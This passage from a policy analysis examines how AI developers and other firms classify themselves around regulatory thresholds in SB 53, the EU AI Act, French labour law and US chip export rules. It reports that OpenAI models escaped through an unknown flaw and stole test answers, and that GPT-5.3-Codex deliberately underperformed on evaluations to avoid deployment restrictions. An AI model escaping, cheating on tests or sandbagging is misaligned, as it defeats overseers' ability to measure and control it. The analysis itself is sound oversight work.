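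### The developer's judgment and the employer's

An employer in New York City who decides whether a score "outweighs" other factors makes the same kind of judgment as a developer who assesses whether its own model meets a capability threshold. The employer has less freedom in some respects and more in others.

| Step | Employer under Local Law 144 | Large developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the line | The city did this: more weight than any other criterion | The developer writes its own definition |
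| Measuring | The employer may never measure the weight at all | The developer chooses tests and pass marks |
| Judging the result | The employer or its lawyer | The developer's staff and leaders |
| Benefit of staying below the line | No audit and no notices | Fewer safeguards and less delay, but the reporting duties remain |
| What outsiders can see | Usually nothing | The framework and a summary of the risk assessment for each new frontier model |

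Unlike an employer, which can misapply the city's definition but can't rewrite it, a developer sets its own threshold and can choose wording that it expects its models to satisfy.

An employer gains more than a developer by staying below the threshold, because it then has no further obligations. A developer that rates its model below High is still a large frontier developer and must still publish its assessment. Outsiders can then compare the rating with the developer's framework and object, as they have done several times with OpenAI. Job applicants in New York usually can't check an employer's decision in this way.

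### Disputes over classification

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a company spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get its own card. But Willison's *GPT-4.1* (2025) noted on the day of the release that the model scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems said that the model's safety considerations were substantial but different from those of frontier models, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The company also promised to publish its internal safety evaluations more often.

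OpenAI broke no law by doing this. "Frontier model" had no legal meaning in California at the time, and OpenAI may have meant only that GPT-4.1 was not its best model overall. Under SB 53, a developer's label no longer determines whether a model counts as a frontier model, but OpenAI still wouldn't owe a transparency report for GPT-4.1 if the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involved SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released a model with a High cyber rating but without these safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it needed them only when a High cyber rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range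 autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

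The system card gives the critics some support. Discussing the Cyber Range results, OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through long operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". This doesn't contradict OpenAI's reply, because a model can improve without reaching the required level. But it does suggest that whether the model had enough autonomy depended heavily on where OpenAI set the threshold, which it did not yet know how to measure.

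The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have settled who was right. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere, but the timing is awkward because the company explained the disputed clause in the same document that announced the release. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, and they could treat safety frameworks the same way, which would give developers a reason to write them more clearly.

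A more serious dispute followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, got out through a previously unknown flaw and stole the answers to the test they were taking. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed but saw room for argument, because the framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough.

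Johnston's doubt concerns only half of the definition. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The two models seem to fit this fairly well, since nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could still argue that the attack wasn't novel or the target wasn't hardened.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating. In August it wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, but it did not name the unreleased model. Johnston also returned to his February complaint, arguing that OpenAI could hardly say this time that the models lacked long-range autonomy, since these had reportedly worked on their own for days.

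### When developers gave themselves the higher rating

OpenAI was much more forthcoming about its next model, Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1.

The evidence went well beyond a benchmark score. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking the new test. In expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating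 system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. In July, Johnston had suggested that a strict reader of the framework might demand roughly this kind of attack.

Outside results mostly support the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
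|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but a developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have pointed to the bottom row. The difficulty labels aren't entirely reliable either, since both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones.

Irregular found that Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on that benchmark in February. Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once.

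The rating led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and to hold back some large training runs. Smaller-scale work continued, so this was not a complete halt. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating. It released Astra on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides when it has done so. The company appears to have rated the model candidly, but it alone judged whether its safeguards were good enough for release.

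Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026 the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup could plausibly exceed two.

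METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes 6.09 months, about three days longer than at a factor of exactly two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

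Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research.

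This is a good example of a developer resolving doubt against itself. The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence, though Anthropic had already told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently, and the law gives companies strong reasons not to mislead investors. But for three months, the public had a more reassuring account than the one Anthropic held privately. METR could point this out only because Anthropic had given it access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

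### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Each developer uses its own definitions and tests for its thresholds, so nobody can easily tell whether OpenAI's High threshold is stricter than a competitor's equivalent. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

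Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. The model reads a passage of N tokens and, before each one, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second token, and so on, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss and perplexity. For example, it might give each correct token a probability of 1/6, for a loss of about 1.79 and a perplexity of 6.

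Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He published OpenAI's results for models going back to GPT-3.5 to start the process. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

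Perplexity has an advantage over a fixed compute threshold because it reflects improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses a better algorithm to train a stronger model with the same compute, perplexity falls but the compute count doesn't change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus. He doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because more efficient training seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

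Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them.

Pre-training loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which comes later. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

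Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. With almost no effort, a developer can change its training process so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as capable. For example, it could move some text training to a later stage that the measurement leaves out. If he is right, a limit on loss would be about as easy to avoid as the definition in New York City's hiring law.

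He also worried that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are convincing against using loss as the only limit, but Pachocki had proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan didn't reject it either, but he wanted developers also to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That last measure would involve a lot of judgment, since Anthropic had trouble deciding whether AI was speeding up its own research by more or less than a factor of two.

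### Capability tests compared with compute

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) also quotes Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations in a single training run, many of them far fewer. They include models that advanced the frontier. This disclosure matters more for SB 53 than Kaplan's comments on loss.

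SB 53 also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so some of these models may be above California's threshold. Models below the threshold need no transparency report. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a competitor with equally efficient methods might never qualify as a frontier developer. Anthropic spends enough on computing to pay for much larger training runs, so a lack of money doesn't explain the low figures.

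On this evidence, capability tests track risk considerably better than training compute does, at least for cyberattacks. Unlike a count of training operations, OpenAI's tests could distinguish GPT-5.3-Codex from its predecessor and Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, and show what had changed, such as the ability to take over a hardened operating system.

Capability tests have problems that measuring compute doesn't. They quickly become too easy to measure further progress, as ExploitBench did when Astra scored 100%. Results also depend on how much effort the tester puts in. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how many steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company models complete when allowed to write increasing amounts of text, up to 100 million tokens. At that limit, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A developer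 that stopped its tests much earlier could honestly report a lower score.

A model may also lower its own score. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. In some cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

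Much of the discretion comes from the wording of the definitions. If a developer and an attorney general disagree about training compute, they can usually resolve most of the dispute by checking computer logs, but they can't use logs to determine whether Hugging Face was a "hardened target". Developers could reduce the problem by publishing their pass marks before testing a model, stating how many attempts and tokens they will allow, and letting an outside evaluator choose some of the tests.

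Capability tests alone would also be a poor way to decide which companies a law covers, because a company would have to run expensive tests to find out whether the law required them. SB 53 avoids this problem by using compute and revenue to select companies and capability to determine their safeguards. This approach is sensible, but it leaves out capable models from companies that have never crossed the compute threshold. Based on McCandlish's figures, such models may soon be common.

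## What companies did at numerical thresholds in other regulation

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there is no well-documented case of a developer keeping a training run just under 10^26 operations to avoid it. Other laws have used numerical thresholds for much longer. The usual sign of avoidance is *bunching*, an abnormally large cluster of companies or products just below a threshold, often with a gap just above it.

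To measure bunching by company size, researchers count the companies at each size and fit a smooth curve to the sizes well away from the threshold. They then extend the curve across the part they left out and compare the number of companies it predicts with the actual number. The curve is often a power law, in which the number of companies with n employees is proportional to n^(−β). For French manufacturers, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated β at about 1.8. For every company with 49 employees, there should therefore be

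(50/49)^(−1.8) ≈ 0.96

companies with 50. In French tax returns for 2018, 1,213 companies reported 49 employees and only 537 reported 50, a ratio of 0.44.

### French companies with 49 employees

French companies take on several duties when they reach 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most, they had to share profits with employees, set up a health and safety committee and organise elections for a works council, which represents staff.

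Garicano and his co-authors interpreted the cluster of companies at 49 workers as a sign that they were choosing not to grow. They calculated that the duties cost companies as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost France the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP, mainly through unemployment. The jump in costs at the threshold was small, about a fifth of one average salary for a company that hired its fiftieth worker, and each later hire added a little more.

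But employers report the headcounts in tax returns themselves. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated them from the payroll records that companies send to the social security system, using the same definition and dates, and the cluster at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that understated their size rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Companies that really had 50 employees were unusually likely to understate by exactly one, and those that had 51 by exactly two, which put their reported size at 49. Honest counting errors would not produce this pattern, which was still visible in companies more than 20 employees over the threshold.

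Companies could misreport their headcount with little risk because it generally did not affect their taxes and nobody checked it. Most of the duties depended on full-time equivalents instead, but the declared headcount was often the only figure that unions and employees could look up. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but barely changed when the actual number of full-time equivalents passed 49. In practice, a company could avoid the duty by declaring a lower number.

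This doesn't entirely refute the earlier study. Garicano and colleagues got similar results from payroll data, because their estimate depends mostly on the lower number of companies at every size above 50, and less on the spike at 49. They also found that companies just below 50 were unusually productive, as one would expect if some good companies were staying small to avoid the threshold.

The newest official study supports a weaker version of their view. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif*, found no pile-up at 49 in payroll data from 2015 to 2022, but found about 4,370 more companies with 30 to 49 employees than their fitted line predicted. Some companies may therefore stop growing long before the threshold, though this assumes that company sizes would follow a straight line on a logarithmic graph without the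 law. The researchers call the effect modest. They found no sign that companies split into subsidiaries, replaced workers with machines or took on apprentices, who don't count towards the total, to stay below the threshold. Splitting may be unattractive because a court can treat related companies as one unit and count their staff together.

French companies near the threshold thus seem mostly to have changed their measured headcount, and perhaps their actual hiring slightly. Legislators responded in 2019 by softening the threshold. Since 2020, many of the duties have applied only after a company has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row, and one full year below 50 restarts the count. A company with 55 employees for four years and 49 in the fifth can therefore return to 55 without taking on those duties for several more years.

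In 2018 the government had also begun sending each company an official headcount calculated from its payroll. The gap in the tax returns has narrowed since. In 2016, 39 companies reported 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that reported 48 or 49, and by 2022 that number had risen to 52. The ratio started to rise in 2018, before the five-year rule took effect, so the official headcount may explain part of the increase.

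### Chips built to fit an export limit

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, the rule covered chips that could perform at least 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and transfer data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds.

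Nvidia responded with the A800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the chip's other main specifications were the same or nearly the same. Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to The Express Tribune. Nvidia later made the H800, a version of its newer H100, for the same market.

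Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower links between chips waste some time but don't reduce how much arithmetic each chip can do. CSET reports that BIS concluded chips with slower links could offer "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. Nvidia's change to its product was real and legal, but it affected a feature that customers could manage without. The result was close to reclassification, because the chip no longer met the definition but most of the risk remained.

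BIS rewrote the rule a year later. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect that November. It dropped link speed altogether and used two other measures for data-centre chips:

- A performance score, which is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The old limit of 600 trillion 8-bit operations becomes 4,800.
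- Performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

A data-centre chip needs a full licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. A chip that scores 3,000 and has an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 6, so it needs a full licence. If the company spreads the same performance over 800 square millimetres, the density falls to 3.75 and the chip qualifies for a lighter procedure, but it costs more to make. A company can't avoid the licence requirement by putting several weaker chips on one circuit board, because BIS adds their scores together.

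Bureau of Industry and Security officials described the density limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds". They also required exporters to notify them about some chips just below the limits, which would show early if products were clustering there again. On October 23, before the official start date, the government told Nvidia that the controls on the A800, the H800 and several other chips applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

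Two chips are too few for a statistical test of bunching, but Nvidia stated its motive. BIS seems to have learned from the experience. In January 2026 it became more willing to license exports to China of chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy only to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so nobody can design a new chip to fit. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the exporter must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch.

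Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting chips in other countries instead of buying them. This changed the legal form of the deal but provided the same computing power. CSET pointed out the gap in 2023, and BIS took some smaller steps before it adopted a binding rule against such rentals in November 2026. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries, and takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule relies less on a numerical threshold. It gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026).

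### Platforms that count their own users

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. The Commission fined AliExpress, a shopping site with 104.3 million users, €550 million under the Act in July 2026.

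Companies count their own users and publish the result. Telegram, a messaging app, reported 41 million for the six months to February 2024, 9% below the threshold. EU officials doubted the figure, according to Bloomberg sources cited in heise online's *EU examines stricter classification of Telegram*. They were also discussing with Telegram how to define the platform, because the app combines private messages with public channels that anyone can follow. Such a company could lower its number by counting people differently or leaving out part of its service. No one has shown that Telegram did so, and the figure may have been correct.

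WhatsApp is a useful comparison because it has the same mixture of private messages and public channels. In February 2025 it reported 46.8 million users (Kroet, 2025), only 4% above the threshold. If its owner, Meta, had been determined to avoid the duties, it would surely have looked for two million users to leave out of its count. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox also each reported at least 45 million users before the Commission designated them in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Self-reporting doesn't always lead companies to underreport.

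A proper test for bunching would be difficult here too. The Commission has designated only 28 services, and statements like Discord's (2026) that its number of users is "well below 45 million" are too imprecise for such a test.

The Commission makes the final decision and can use information other than the company's own figure. This is a stronger check than French companies faced on their tax returns, but it is slow. The Commission designated WhatsApp's Channels feature in January 2026, eleven months after the company reported that it was over the threshold, and Meta then had until mid-May to comply.

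### When avoidance pays

A company gains by staying below a threshold if

D > A + pF

where D is the cost of the duties above the threshold, A is what the company gives up to stay below, p is the chance that a regulator catches a false report, and F is the penalty. Avoidance is therefore most likely when costs jump sharply at the threshold, adjusting is cheap and verification is weak.

These conditions don't all have to hold at once. In France, the costs at the threshold were modest, but companies could easily report 49 employees on a form, and nobody checked. Nvidia's chips were easy to test, but this didn't deter the company because its changes were lawful. It stood to lose sales of its best chips in China, and slowing the links between chips was a cheap way to keep those sales. Better verification prevents false reports but doesn't stop a company from lawfully changing the feature that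 the law measures.

For a leading AI developer, D is small compared with A. Suppose that complying with SB 53 takes 20 full-time staff at $400,000 each, or $8 million a year, and that the developer has $6 billion in annual sales. Building a weaker model to avoid the law would lose the developer money if it reduced sales by more than about 0.13%. Avoiding the law would actually save less than $8 million, since the major developers published safety frameworks before any law required them.

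How much weaker the model would be depends on the size of the run the developer had planned. Anson Ho's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. Suppose a developer cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25. Better methods would make up the difference in

log₁₀(1.2 / 0.99) ≈ 0.08 years,

or about a month. If it had planned 5 × 10^26 operations, the same calculation gives more than eight months. Competitors would have the better methods too, so the developer would stay roughly that far behind them. Few companies at the frontier would accept an eight-month delay to save $8 million a year, but some might accept one month.

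Companies that could get below a compute threshold with a small cut often have little reason to do so. In California, a developer below the revenue limit takes on only light duties when it crosses the compute threshold, and the attorney general can't fine it for ignoring them. Bunching is more likely at the European threshold, because even a startup that crosses it takes on the full set of duties. A startup could avoid the presumption by cutting a run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations by less than a fifth, though the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold makes this less attractive.

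Staff costs may also understate D. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a shorter brief on the French findings, suggests that some managers avoided works councils because they did not want to share control, regardless of what the councils cost. A developer might similarly dislike publishing a safety framework that an attorney general can enforce against it. This is a reason to avoid becoming a large developer, but it is too late for companies that already are.

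If developers start to avoid the compute thresholds, they will probably do as Nvidia did and reduce the measured quantity with little loss of capability, for example through distillation. Misreporting like that seen in France is more plausible for training runs close to a threshold, where a developer can choose between defensible ways of counting compute.

Researchers would have trouble detecting either from a graph. Only a few dozen models are near 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of their compute can be wrong by a factor of three, which would blur any cluster. Developers also have good technical reasons to stay below the threshold, as Anthropic apparently did with most of its 2026 models. Economists could distinguish real restraint from misreporting in France because the state already held payroll records for almost every employee. No government appears to hold comparable records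 of training runs.

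## Checking a claim to be outside the law

A company that considers itself outside one of these laws usually tells nobody. To check whether it is right, a regulator must notice that a report is missing and then find out why, often from the company itself. The laws differ in how much they help the regulator do this.

| | Local Law 144 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
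| Must the company notify anyone? | No | No | No, though outsiders can see that it isn't on the register of large developers | Yes, if a model reaches 10^25 operations or the company learns that it will |
| Must it record its reasons? | No | No | No express duty | Above 10^25, it must argue its case to the Commission; below, the Commission expects it to keep compute estimates |
| Who can demand evidence? | DCWP, though the reach of its powers is unclear | The attorney general, under general powers | The attorney general, under general powers; the new state office can add reporting duties | The Commission, from any provider of a general-purpose model |
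| Who can overrule it? | A tribunal or court, if DCWP brings a case | A court, if the attorney general sues | Ultimately a court | The Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice |
| What can a wrong claim cost? | Up to $1,500 a day for each violation | $1 million per violation for a large developer, nothing for a smaller one | $1 million, then $3 million, for a large developer, plus $1,000 a day for not registering | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

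A company can make a false claim without changing its product. It therefore gains if D, the cost of the duties, is greater than pF, the chance of detection times the fine. Take the developer from the earlier example, with $6 billion in annual sales and $8 million in compliance costs. Its maximum European fine is $180 million, so a false claim stops paying once the chance of detection passes

8 / 180 ≈ 4.4%

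In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The developer would gain financially even if it were certain to be caught, unless the attorney general proved at least eight violations a year. A company of that size would also worry about its reputation, and it could hardly hide a frontier model.

### How the European procedure works

Of the four laws, only the EU's makes a company argue for its exemption. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the current procedure for a model that reaches 10^25 operations:

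1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. If its engineers settle on a run of 3 × 10^25 operations on March 1, the notice is due by March 15, perhaps months before training ends.
2. The law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission doesn't have to prove this.
3. The developer may send arguments with its notice that the model is an exception because of its "specific characteristics". For example, it could submit test results showing that an inefficient run produced a model no better than much smaller ones.
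4. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not "sufficiently substantiated", and the model then counts as posing systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision.

It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the computer logs and the test results.

For models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the procedure relies much more on the Commission. Read literally, Article 52 requires notice of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute was used to train it. But a developer has no clear point at which it must conclude that its model matches the most advanced ones, and few developers are likely to notify the Commission unprompted.

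The Commission can therefore designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. It applies criteria in an annex to the act, such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users, and it can update those criteria. The Commission could designate a model such as Kimi K2.5, which is strong but was trained with less compute than the threshold, if its developer offers it in Europe.

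A developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only with detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders could tell which models the stricter duties apply to.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the powers to enforce these rules. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers the Office can use in sequence. It can first demand documents from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if the scientific panel raises an alert, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the worst case, withdraw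 the model.

The power to demand documents matters most for checking exemptions, because it applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. A company can't avoid questions about its training compute by claiming to be below the threshold. It can also be fined for an incomplete or misleading reply, so it has reason to answer carefully even if it believes the stricter duties don't apply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. With that many recipients, some probably consider their models too small to pose systemic risk. In early December the Commission was still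 assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its later requests, according to Stanciuc.

The Commission does not appear to have announced a designation, ruled publicly on a rebuttal or published its list of models by then, so the parts of the procedure that go furthest beyond American law are untested.

Some of this checking may be happening in private. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its officials' preferred first tool. Private talks are sensible while both sides are learning, but outsiders can't tell whether the Commission has accepted a company's claim to be below the threshold, or why.

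The Commission also has to wait for some older models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers generally have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. xAI has this extra time for Grok 4 if it offered the model in Europe at its release in July 2025, although Grok 4 is well above even California's threshold.

Staffing may be a bigger constraint. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people in July. Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has far fewer companies to watch than New York City's consumer agency does, but checking one compute estimate or running one serious evaluation could occupy several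 specialists for weeks.

### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must send legislators its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027, but neither the department nor the attorney general can change those definitions.

If the department recommended a lower compute threshold in January 2027, legislators would have to write and pass a bill, the governor would have to sign it, and it would normally take effect in January 2028. By Anson Ho's central estimate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in that year. Legislators could allow for the delay by choosing a threshold suited to the year it takes effect, but they would be relying on a forecast with a very wide range.

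*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the EU's power to designate smaller models with an abandoned California clause under which the attorney general could only propose legislation about developers behind the frontier. The paper calls the Californian procedure much slower but more democratic, and the same is true of the annual review. Elected legislators should probably decide whether the law covers ten companies or a hundred, but they are less well placed to revise the exponent in a threshold every year.

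SB 53 doesn't require developers to give the department their compute figures, so the department may depend on the same outside estimates as everyone else when it judges whether 10^26 is still the right threshold.

### Employees and cloud companies

Someone inside the company usually knows whether its claim is true. At a developer, this may be the engineer who keeps the training logs. At the Manhattan employer, any recruiter could say whether anyone reads the 950 lowest-scoring CVs.

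SB 53's whistleblower rules may not protect the engineer, because they cover only safety staff at frontier developers. The engineer may not count as safety staff, and whether the company is a frontier developer is the point in dispute. California's general whistleblower law is broader. It protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken a law, so an engineer who reasonably but wrongly believes that a run passed 10^26 operations should have some protection. The attorney general also runs a hotline for such reports, according to the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis.

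New York legislators dropped whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act, a decision CSIS calls a missed opportunity. A 2026 Connecticut act that mainly concerns other uses of AI includes such protections for staff at certain advanced developers, according to the law firm Shipman & Goodwin.

In Europe, people who work with AI providers can report violations through a secure online tool. Companies that build products on another company's model can report that company through a separate channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These companies may notice that a model performs far better than they would expect from its developer's compute figure. The Commission's public complaint tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, so it isn't a general channel for complaints about the underlying models.

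Cloud companies have another kind of evidence. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify their customers, according to CSIS. SB 53 has no such rule.

Cloud records are better at proving that a company is outside the law than at proving that it is inside. Suppose a developer owns no chips and rented 20 million chip-hours, on chips that can each perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Even if they never paused, they performed no more than

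(2 × 10^7) × 3,600 × 10^15 = 7.2 × 10^25

operations, so the developer can't have passed 10^26 by itself. If it rented 100 million chip-hours instead, the records wouldn't settle the matter, because it may have used most of them to run finished models for customers.

A developer can also divide its work among several suppliers. At 40% utilisation, 25 million chip-hours produce 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so a developer that rents this much from each of three cloud companies could reach 1.08 × 10^26 without any of them seeing a run above the threshold. Someone would have to add up the three records to detect this, and the largest developers also have their own chips. A reporting duty for cloud companies would therefore catch some false claims, but would require collecting commercial information about many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

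### Hiring tools in Connecticut and Europe

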